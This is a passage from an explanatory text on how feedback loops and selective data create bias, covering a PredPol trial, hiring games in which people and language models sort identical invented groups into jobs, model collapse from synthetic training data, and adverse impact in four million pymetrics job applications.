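The shares hardly differ, and the algorithm did not significantly change the total number of arrests in any division. But arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled (from 102 to 208 in Southwest, for example). Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, because the algorithm's areas also had more reported crime. Compared with the analysts' areas, the algorithm's areas had about the same number of arrests per reported crime in two divisions and fewer in Foothill.

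There were too few arrests in the target areas to support firm conclusions. Black people's share of arrests there rose from 70% to 76% in Southwest and from 6% to 15% in Foothill, where the 15% represents nine people. Across the three divisions, the difference in ethnic make-up was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real difference of several percentage points.

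The trial compared an algorithm with human analysts, so it would show no difference if both were equally biased. Brantingham and colleagues state that they can't tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. Only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public end in arrest, and the researchers had no data on stops and searches that didn't. They consider it improbable that such stops increased without affecting arrests.

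The trial was also a weak test of feedback. The algorithm learned from crimes that the public mostly reports, not from arrests or drug offences that officers find themselves. In the urn model, a feedback loop does the least damage with this kind of data. And because each day's map was chosen at random, the algorithm's and the analysts' maps covered the same streets and drew on the same accumulating records. If the algorithm had slowly distorted those records, the distortion could have affected the analysts' maps too, and a comparison between days would have missed it.

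Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of system. They write that pessimism may be justified if forecasts rely on arrests, personal information or crimes that police have discretion over. They also disclose that two of them, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol and are directors of the company. Random assignment and published counts make the results easier to trust despite that interest, but an independent trial would be valuable.

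Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites a later investigation of PredPol in use, from 2021, which found that its predictions disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. This finding and the trial's result can both be right, because the trial measured whom police arrested, not where the software sent them. The pattern in the predictions doesn't show whether feedback caused it, since unequal reporting or real differences in crime could produce the same pattern.

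### Predictive policing in 2026

Police forces still use crime forecasts, and assessments of them remain mixed. Jillian Snider reviews the American record in *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026 by the R Street Institute, a think tank. Snider regards the most transparent forecasts of where crime will occur as an extension of hot spot policing, which concentrates patrols where crime clusters and has strong evidence behind it. Other uses have had weaker results and raise legitimate questions about bias and civil liberties. Snider concludes that forecasting holds promise if agencies use it carefully and check that it works.

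Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, reports that police departments across the United States also increasingly use AI to draft reports, analyse evidence and manage body-camera footage.

Forecasts about individuals are more contentious than forecasts about places. Lum and Isaac describe Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man in Chicago. In 2013, a police commander visited him and warned him not to commit further crimes. McDaniel had no violent criminal record, but he was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" that the police had compiled from location and arrest data.

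Similar methods now draw on much more than police records. A September 2026 Techdirt post, filed under *predictive policing*, describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media into the US Border Patrol. According to 404 Media, the agency runs secretive units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the units learn from the searches that follow, their data will also have selective labels.

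## How bias can arise between identical groups

In the urn model, two areas with equal crime can end up with very different shares of patrols through luck alone. Identical groups of people can also end up being treated differently, even if the decision-maker starts with no data and no prejudice. This happens when the decision-maker explores too little, repeating a choice that works and learning little about the alternatives. Li and colleagues describe real hiring as a trade-off between selecting from groups with proven records and learning about under-represented groups, which a firm can do only by hiring from them.

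### A game with four invented groups

Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, isolated the effect with an online hiring game. Players acted as consultants to the mayor of a fictional city, whose residents belonged to four invented groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In each of 40 rounds, one of 20 kinds of job opened, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor, and the player recommended someone from one of the groups. Players earned a point, worth real money, for each hire who succeeded. They never learned how people from the other three groups would have done in that round, so the outcomes were selective labels.

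Every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job, but the players didn't know this. The groups were the same size and no player belonged to any of them, so neither a shortage of applicants nor group loyalty could explain unequal treatment.

Players still tended to sort the groups into different kinds of work. One player gave Aimas mostly high-status, high-trust jobs, such as doctor, and Rekus mostly low-status, low-trust ones, such as janitor. That player later rated Aimas as trustworthy and competent and Rekus as neither. Other players sorted the groups much less. In a comparison condition, people who watched the mayor choose at random, rather than making the choices themselves, rated the four groups as more alike.

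### How early luck decides who gets another chance

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, explain the process with a simpler game, in which players choose helpers rather than employees. Their simulated player starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each group. After s successes and f failures, its estimate of a group's success rate is

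(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

An untried group therefore has an estimate of 50%. One success raises this to 67%, and one failure lowers it to 33%.

The simulated player picks each group with a probability equal to the chance, on the evidence so far, that the group is the best one. This standard method is called Thompson sampling. At the start, each of the four groups has a 25% chance of selection. Suppose the player happens to pick a Tufa. If the Tufa helps, the chance of picking a Tufa in the next round rises to 40%. If not, it falls to 10%. As long as Tufas keep helping and the other groups remain untried, the chance after s successes is

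(s + 1) / (s + 4),

which comes to 50% after two successes and 77% after nine.

A failure matters most when it comes early. If the first Tufa fails, which happens one time in ten, the estimate for Tufas stays at 33% until the player tries another one, which the failure has made less likely. A failure matters much less for a favourite group. After nine successes and one failure, its estimate is 83%, while an untried group's is still 50%. The player's estimates then differ by 33 percentage points, even though the groups are identical.

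In simulations of 40 rounds, the player mostly chose one group and rated it above the others. When the groups' true success rates ranged from 10% to 90%, the same strategy found the best group and estimated most of the rates accurately. The researchers call the strategy "locally adaptive" because the player learns only enough about each group to find a rewarding one. Two experiments with 2,404 people in total produced the same pattern.

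In the hiring game, players also apply what they learn about one job to similar jobs. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske imagine a manager who hires someone from a blue group as a garbage collector, and the hire succeeds. The manager then hires a blue group member as a doctor, who happens to fail. When a job for a veterinarian opens, the manager remembers the doctor and tries someone from a yellow group, who succeeds. After three hires, yellows seem suited to medicine and blues to collecting garbage.

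### Language models in the same game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the hiring game. Each model saw its earlier choices and their results in the conversation, so it could learn from experience without retraining. The researchers ran 30 games of 40 rounds for each model and type of prompt, shuffled the order of the jobs each time and kept the success rate at 90%.

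They divided the jobs into four types, according to whether people associate them with high or low competence and high or low warmth. For each group of candidates, they then calculated the entropy of its hires,

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of the group's hires that fall in job type j. H is 2 if the group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 0 if they are all of one type. The stratification index is

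2 − (average H across the groups),

averaged over all the games. It runs from 0, when every group has an even mix of jobs, to 2, when each group works in only one type. A group with seven of its ten hires in one type and one in each of the others has an H of 1.36, so it contributes 0.64 to the average.

| Decision-maker | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
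| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning in writing first | 0.89 |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs per game, and ten random jobs rarely divide evenly among four types. If each group had one main type of job and its remaining hires were spread evenly over the other three, the main type would account for about 76% of the group's hires at the human score, 90% at the models' average and 98% at o3's score.

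The index measures whether groups are sorted into different jobs, not whether any group is excluded. A consultant who gave every job to Tufas would score 0, because the Tufas would have an even mix of jobs and the other groups would have no hires to measure.

These figures come from an earlier version of the paper, which tested models from 2025 and before. Wu and colleagues published a revision in July 2026. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, the newest models in the revision were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and language models scored 65% higher than people. With people at 0.84, that puts the models' average index at 1.39, the same as before. Developers have released stronger models since then.

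In the earlier version, newer and larger models sorted the groups more than others in the same family. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test for social stereotypes in single answers, tended to do worse in the game. A developer who relied on a test like BBQ could conclude that a new model was fairer and miss a bias that appears only over many decisions.

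### Why the pattern changes from run to run

A language model might sort the groups into different jobs because something in its training text makes "Tufa" sound like a doctor's name. In that case, Tufas should get the same jobs in every game. Wu and colleagues checked this by measuring how much each group's mix of jobs differed between games, from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for no overlap. The difference averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people. Tufas might be doctors in one game and janitors in the next, which rules out a fixed link between names and jobs as the main explanation.

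The variation doesn't prove that candidates' successes and failures caused the sorting. The order of the jobs also changed between games, so a model that stuck with whichever group it first hired for each type of job would produce varied patterns too. Under either explanation, the bias arises during the game.

Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception, with the lowest variation score of any model (0.30) when it answered directly. The researchers also tested the models for initial preferences by giving them one vacancy at a time, with no earlier results, and combining 400 choices for each model and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's index was 0.23, again when it answered directly, while most of the others scored 0.10 or less. Some models probably did have slight preferences at the start, because random assignment would score only about 0.02 over 400 choices. Wu and colleagues point out that all these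 indices are below the random baseline of 0.25, but that baseline is for 40 choices.

Existing stereotypes had a much clearer effect when the researchers replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates and used jobs stereotypically associated with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.21 to 1.52 on the stratification index but only 0.14 to 0.30 on variation. They gave the same groups similar jobs from game to game, which suggests that they were mostly repeating stereotypes from their training.

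### Attempts to make the models explore

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, lowered the index for most of the frontier models. Many of these reductions were not statistically significant, and every model still sorted the groups far more than random assignment would. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did no better. Of the four models tested this way, only Qwen 2.5 72B improved significantly, and its index was still 0.91.

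Lowering the success rate from 90% to 10% had a larger effect, since a consultant who rarely sees a success has little to repeat. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned in writing but was still 1.23 when it answered directly. GPT-4o did best overall at the 10% rate, so the researchers retested it with more realistic rates, which ranged from 6% to 87% by job. Its index rose to 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with written reasoning.

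Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, helped only sometimes. An explicit goal worked much better. Wu and colleagues offered a bonus of

1 / (1 + n)

points for each hire, where n is the number of earlier hires from the same group for that type of job. The first Tufa in a type of job earns a full extra point, the second half a point and the third a third. With ten jobs of each type, a consultant who reserves each type for one group collects about 12 bonus points over the game, while one who divides each type as evenly as possible collects about 27. Almost every model then sorted the groups less than random assignment would, although Gemini remained biased.

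In a further experiment with 807 people, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske found that players spread jobs more evenly when they received the same kind of diversity bonus, when the success rate was lower, or when travel restrictions made some groups unavailable at random. Each change also made players rate the groups as more alike, but this effect was weaker. Because each change encouraged or forced players to explore, the experiment is good evidence that too little exploration caused the sorting.

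### Whether sorting matters when everyone succeeds

Repeating a choice that works 90% of the time seems reasonable. In this game, any consultant can expect 36 successes from 40 hires, whoever gets the jobs. Sorting the groups therefore doesn't lower the employer's expected successes, and Bai, Griffiths and Fiske agree that the strategy benefits the person using it.

An even division of each type of job would serve the employer just as well, and it would make a large difference to the candidates. Suppose a consultant gives all ten jobs like doctor to Tufas and all ten jobs like janitor to Wekis. Precision is about 90% for both groups, and if the other two groups also get ten jobs each, overall selection rates are equal. Yet every Tufa who would have made a good doctor gets the job and no equally able Weki does, so the true positive rate for these jobs is 100% for Tufas and 0% for Wekis. This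 is the largest possible violation of equal opportunity. A consultant can cause it without being prejudiced or foolish, but the rejected Wekis still have no reason to accept the result.

The defence is also weaker when groups differ, because a consultant who settles too early may miss the best candidates. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving each group a 90% success rate in one type of job and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help.

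These results show that the models' beliefs about the groups were unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that better exploration would have found the right answer. Even a consultant who divided 80 hires evenly would make only five for each combination of group and job type, far too few to tell a 90% success rate from an 85% one.

The diversity bonus also has a greater downside when groups really differ. When Wu and colleagues gave each type of job one group that suited it best, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires. An employer who doesn't know whether groups differ can't be sure in advance that the bonus won't reduce successful hires.

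### From the game to real hiring

The game shows that bias can arise without prejudiced records, unequal ability or a shortage of candidates from any group. It can't measure how often this happens in real firms, where all these causes may be present at once.

Wu and colleagues found similar sorting when the models assigned military conscripts to camps or refugees to Canadian cities, so the result doesn't depend on the details of one game. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, a 2025 paper on a simulated workplace, also found that language-model agents formed stereotypes from neutral starting conditions. However, all these settings are artificial.

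Unlike a real employer, the consultant in the game knows nothing about candidates except their group. Real applicants have qualifications and experience, which give an employer other ways to explain why one hire succeeded and another failed. In the refugee version, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, and most models came close to random assignment. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. A hiring system with detailed, relevant information about applicants might therefore rely much less on group membership than the models in the game did.

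The game also reports success or failure immediately after each hire, whereas an employer may wait months to find out whether someone is good at the job. Slow feedback gives a system fewer chances to form or correct a stereotype. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske add that their online players may not represent people who make hiring decisions, and that financial rewards for demographic diversity could meet resistance inside an institution.

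Because luck determines which group gets which jobs, the patterns at different employers could cancel out. If a thousand firms each ran their own version of the game, Tufas might be the group favoured as doctors in about a quarter of them. An audit that pooled all the firms' records could find no disadvantage for any group, even if every firm had divided its jobs sharply by group.

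## Models trained on the output of other models

The language models in the hiring game learned from the results of their own earlier choices. A model can also learn from synthetic data, which is text or pictures that another model produced. Some developers create synthetic data on purpose, and others collect it by accident because much of their training text comes from the web.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of the pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 27.5% on the least-connected sites, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and 11.6% on the most central ones.

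A model that writes text or labels pictures can pass its errors to later models trained on its output, even if it never makes a decision about anyone. It creates the records itself, whereas a lender's model influences which outcomes are recorded.

### Why rare cases disappear

A generative model learns how common different patterns are in its training data and produces new examples in similar proportions. Its output is therefore a new sample, and a model trained only on that output has no other information about the original population.

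Suppose a collection of 1,000 biographies includes two of deaf surgeons. A model that matched the proportions perfectly would still have a 13.5% chance of producing no deaf surgeons in its own 1,000 biographies. If each new model learns only from its predecessor's output, the chance that deaf surgeons have disappeared rises to about 54% after five rounds. Once they disappear, later models have no examples of them to learn from. A group with 50 biographies in the original collection would almost certainly still appear after five rounds.

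Researchers call this deterioration model collapse, but they use the term inconsistently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from a small rise in average error to the loss of rare cases. They also calculate that total collapse, where only one kind of output remains, takes a number of training rounds roughly proportional to the size of the dataset. For a dataset the size of the web's text, that would mean trillions of models, though rare cases can disappear much sooner.

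Bad luck in sampling removes whatever is rare, whoever it concerns. The loss becomes systematic when a model favours its most likely answer.

### When bias stays stable

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) imagine a set of photographs of female health workers. Two thirds are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", but nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. As with the cooking pictures, a model that maximises accuracy gives every new picture the majority label. If there are as many new pictures as old ones, 83% of the combined data is then labelled "nurse". A model that instead labels a random two thirds of the new pictures "nurse" keeps the share at 67%.

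The researchers turned this into a limit on how far bias can grow. Each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. Write δ for the largest gap between how often a model gives an answer and how often that answer appears in its training data. If the data have a bias of b, the model's bias is at most b + δ. The new examples mix k with that bias and m with none, so in the worst case b settles where

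b = (b + δ) × k / (m + k),

which gives b = δ × k/m. The model's own bias is then

b + δ = δ × (m + k)/m.

The limit is twice δ if models label half of new examples, and five times δ if they label 80%. Without new human labels, there is no limit. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the dataset grows, and that people keep labelling the same kinds of pictures in the same way.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit by repeatedly retraining image classifiers, starting with 50,000 pictures and adding 5,000 each round. In one test, half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy had improved. The classifier's answers had nearly the same proportions as its training data, even though it didn't pick labels at random.

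The second test used the collection in which Zhao and colleagues had found exaggerated gender imbalances. In activities with a female majority, women were 70% of the people in the data but 90% of those in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds, women's share of the predictions was 97% when the model labelled 80% of new pictures and 95% when it labelled half. Activities with a male majority became more male. The theorem did not guarantee stability here. With a starting gap of 20 points, its upper limit on the final gap was at least 40 points, but the gap could not exceed 30 points because the data were already 70% female.

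Drift also depends on how a language model chooses its words. Taori and Hashimoto compared random sampling from likely words with beam search, which seeks the most probable continuation. Over repeated rounds, the average number of quotation marks in a text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The share of toxic texts stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, so the drift was not always harmful. Training the beam-search model for five times as long cut the final average number of quotation marks to 0.8, but it made the writing less coherent and more than doubled how often the model repeated its training text.

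Stability is also a limited goal, because a model that perfectly reproduces the proportions in its data will preserve any selection bias in the original data.

### Chains of image models and a proposed correction

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of models and measured the effects on different groups. In one set-up, each classifier learned from labels assigned by its predecessor. The classifiers had to decide whether digits in pictures from two collections were below five, and the researchers coloured the digits red or green to create two artificial groups. Over 40 generations, accuracy fell by 10% to 15%. In the harder collection, the gaps between the groups' selection rates and between their error rates each grew by about 20 percentage points.

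A developer who checked each classifier only against its predecessor's labels would have missed this, because accuracy measured that way was nearly 100%. In the easier collection, the apparent gap in error rates averaged under 6 points in each generation, but the real gap grew to more than 20 points.

In another set-up, each model generated pictures to train the next. When the original pictures were photographs of celebrities, the share of men fell from 42% to zero within ten generations, according to a classifier that guessed gender. In a collection of coloured digits, however, the digits gradually turned into blurred eights while the balance of colours changed little, and a collection of faces balanced by race and gender kept its group balance as the pictures deteriorated. It is therefore hard to predict which group a chain of models will lose.

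The researchers propose a correction called STAR, which changes the batches of examples a model trains on. For a batch of 256, STAR draws 320 examples and tries to include 64 from each of the four combinations of two groups and two labels. If a combination falls short of this quota, STAR fills the remaining places at random. A combination that makes up 10% of the examples drawn can therefore rise to at most 12.5% of the batch through the quota. STAR can't restore a combination that the model no longer generates.

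STAR reduced the gaps in selection rates in three of the four chains of classifiers. It didn't help with the racially balanced faces, because the first generator had already produced too few faces of people who weren't white. The method also requires a group label for each person, and for these faces the labels came from a model that identified race correctly only 62% of the time.

In the chains of generators, curating the generators' own training batches usually preserved group balance better than curating the classifiers' batches, though sometimes with lower accuracy. It could also make the results worse, because a small group's pictures pass through the chain more often and accumulate more errors.

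### Five rounds of synthetic biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for similar effects in a language model. They used a version of Qwen2.5 that is tiny by current standards, with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 occupations but an uneven gender split within them. In the test data, for example, about 91% of nurses were women.

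The model then wrote new biographies in one of two ways. With seeded text, it continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human-written biography, so about half of each text was still human-written. With few-shot text, it was given three human-written biographies from an occupation and generated a new one. The researchers trained the model on the generated biographies, replaced them with newly generated ones and repeated the process for five rounds. In recursive training, each round continued from the previous round's model, while iterative training returned to the same starting model each round but used text from the latest model.

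After each round, the model read human biographies from a separate test set and chose between the correct occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap is

√(Σ (men's true positive rate − women's true positive rate)² / 28),

where the sum runs over the occupations. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. A gap of 40 points in seven occupations and none in the others counts the same as a gap of 20 points in all 28.

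The table compares the results of recursive training with those of repeated retraining on the human biographies. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Further rounds | Gap, seeded | Gap, few-shot | Gap, human text | MMLU, seeded | MMLU, few-shot | MMLU, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 42.0 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
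| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 35.5 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 12.6 | 33.8 | 26.9 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | – | 32.1 | 24.6 | – |

With seeded text, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 points. It widened in 20 of the 28 occupations, but attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the sum of squares. The model initially recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses, and 43 points less often by the end. For attorneys, men's advantage grew from 21 to 49 points. The gap shrank for interior designers.

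With few-shot text, the gender gap peaked at 18.8 and then fell to 13.5. The fall is probably not a useful improvement, since a model that guessed everyone's occupation at random would have no gender gap. By the fifth round, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy at recognising occupations had dropped from 80% to 72%.

Iterative training also widened the gap, to 17.9 with seeded text and 18.9 with few-shot text, while the MMLU score stayed above 37. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows more strongly under recursive training, but the final figures support this only for seeded text. The study gives no margins of error. Small differences may be due to chance, since the seeded gap under iterative training fell by 3 points in one round and rose by 4 in the next.

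### Whether fairness worsens first

Proskurina and colleagues argue that a model's fairness deteriorates before its general ability does, which would let bias grow unnoticed. The first-round results support this: with seeded text, the gap rose by 2.7 points under recursive training and 4.3 under iterative training, while MMLU scores hardly changed.

Later rounds are harder to interpret. Between the first and third rounds of recursive training on seeded text, the measured gap stayed near 16 points while general ability deteriorated, with MMLU scores falling from 42.0 to 35.5.

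The researchers also point to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. With seeded text, it fell from 16.1 to 10.6. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's own writing may be easier for it to predict than human writing, so the drop doesn't show that the model was getting better at human language.

The measures of bias also did not all move in the same direction. One score for gender stereotypes, SOFA, doubled over the five rounds of seeded text. On another test, CrowS-Pairs, the model rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 57.8% of pairs at the start, 61.3% after one round and 55.6% after five.

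The comparison with human text gives clearer evidence that synthetic text contributed to the gender gap. After four more rounds of training on human biographies, the model's MMLU score had fallen almost as far as it did with seeded text, probably because training only on biographies made the model worse at other subjects. But the gender gap was 12.6 points, compared with 20.4 with seeded text, so repeated training alone can't explain the wider gap.

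### How much human data helps

In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, more human labels lower the limit on bias. Consistent with this, Wyllie and colleagues found in experiments that performance and fairness generally deteriorated faster as the share of synthetic data rose, and that an even mixture of real and synthetic data greatly slowed the damage.

Keeping old data matters as well. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared models that trained only on their predecessor's output with models that trained on all the data accumulated so far, including the original. For a simple linear model, they proved why the results differ. If each round's data replace the last, every round adds one unit of error, so ten rounds add ten. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/i of the total in round i and adds at most 1/i² units. The sum

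1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Their experiments with small language models gave similar results. Error on test data rose over the generations when new stories replaced old ones, but not when the stories accumulated. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results show that keeping the original dataset helps, but not that human writing in particular does.

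Average error can stay low even when a model loses rare features. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, expect average error to stay under control in realistic training, but they also expect models to lose some rare cases, often harming particular subgroups. They consider it an open question how far accumulating data prevents this.

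*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It proves, in a simplified setting, that a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally performs worse than one trained on the real data alone, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. That comparison keeps the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. Both results can be true, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead add synthetic data to the real data and ask whether error grows without limit.

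The gender gap grew in the seeded biographies even though about half of each text was human-written. This is a reason for caution about any simple rule on the proportions of human-written and model-written text.

### Large models and mixed data

Not all experiments with images find that synthetic data makes bias worse. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) gradually replaced real images with generated ones and found no consistent increase in social bias. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) found that the effect depended on the dataset, the type of model and the quality of the generator.

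Developers of large language models have good reason to use synthetic data, because it can speed up training. Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. But prediction error is an average over all the text, so this result gives little indication of what happened to biases against small groups.

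None of these studies follows social bias through several generations of large language models trained on mixed and filtered data, the kind companies build. Proskurina and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may respond differently and that filtering could change the results substantially. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, leading laboratories already hold text they collected before AI writing was common, so they don't depend entirely on what the web contains now.

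Filtering synthetic data could reduce bias or add to it, depending on what the filter removes. People already filter it informally when they choose which outputs to publish or approve. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites research showing that retraining on synthetic data, combined with feedback from a model's use, can systematically amplify a bias in preferences.

Software that detects AI writing also varies in accuracy. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI-generated text in languages other than English, so a filter based on it would leave most of that text in the training data. A developer could instead collect text only from the most central websites, where AI writing is less common, but this would leave out most of what small businesses, local groups and private individuals publish.

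## What the errors do to the groups that bear them

The gender gap in the synthetic biographies harmed nobody, because no employer used that model to choose people. An error does harm once an organisation acts on it. Someone may lose an opportunity, such as an interview or a loan, or police or a benefits office may suspect an innocent person. If many organisations use the same or similar software, the same person may face the same error repeatedly.

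Researchers can measure such harm only if they have records of what a deployed system did to real people. They had such records for the health-care algorithm that ranked patients by cost and in a large study of job applications. When researchers test a model on invented applicants, they can observe how it behaves but can only infer whether it harms anyone.

### Four million job applications

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

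Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each role, the employer chooses at least 50 current employees as examples. pymetrics then trains a model to distinguish those employees' game results from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, on average 58% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count applicants who aren't recommended as rejected. Positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read them all.

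If a group makes up 6% of the staff in a role, a training sample of 50 employees will include about three of its members. Like the decision model in the police example, the model also learns what the people already selected have in common. pymetrics tries to counter this by adjusting each model to reduce gaps between groups, and the games don't reveal an applicant's name or race.

The researchers checked for adverse impact, which in their study requires two things. A group's selection rate must be below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate, and the difference must be statistically significant. Suppose a model recommends 60% of 200 white applicants and 46% of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.77, which is below 0.8. The test statistic divides the difference between the rates by the variation that chance would produce:

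z = (0.60 − 0.46) / √(0.553 × 0.447 × (1/200 + 1/100)) = 2.3,

where 0.553 is the selection rate for both groups combined. Anything above 1.96 counts as significant, so this position has adverse impact. With 50 Black applicants and the same two rates, z would be 1.8 and the position would pass.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
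| Adverse impact before correction for multiple tests | 136 | 75 | 46 | 17 |
| Adverse impact after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions, after correction | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

The correction matters because testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by luck. Bommasani and colleagues used a method that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%, or about four of the 82 flagged for Black applicants. They note that the uncorrected counts may matter just as much in law, since a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

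If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have advanced. That is more than a quarter of the applications these groups sent to those positions.

When the researchers divided applicants by both race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase from dividing applicants this way may be an artefact. Using more and smaller groups makes the rates noisier, so the highest rate, which is the benchmark for every other group, tends to be higher.

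### Why the pooled results looked fair

Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no gap in selection rates large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains this with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns cancel out in the average. Pooling can hide a gap even if no job favours Black applicants, as these invented figures show:

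| | Black applicants | Recommended | White applicants | Recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 | 240 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 100 | 30 (30%) | 300 | 150 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 400 | 270 (67.5%) | 400 | 230 (57.5%) | 1.17 |

The finance model clearly has adverse impact, but the pooled figures appear to favour Black applicants because more of them applied for the job where most people are accepted.

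US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so the pooled test is the wrong one for a company that screens for many employers. Even grouping positions into broad occupations hid the gaps in every occupation except architecture and engineering. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but according to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from multiple employers, and its worked example appears to combine them. A vendor could therefore pass the audit even if dozens of its models have adverse impact.

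### What the hiring records leave open

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to be too low, because they could not count affected people whose race was not recorded and had to drop positions where too few applicants gave their race. The percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't, the same problem as in the postal survey.

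The data also cover only recommendations, not whom employers hired, and some employers saw three or five grades instead of a simple yes or no. Job losses therefore have to be inferred from the measured loss of recommendations. That inference is reasonable where a recruiter never opens the rejected applications, but a recommended applicant may still not get the job.

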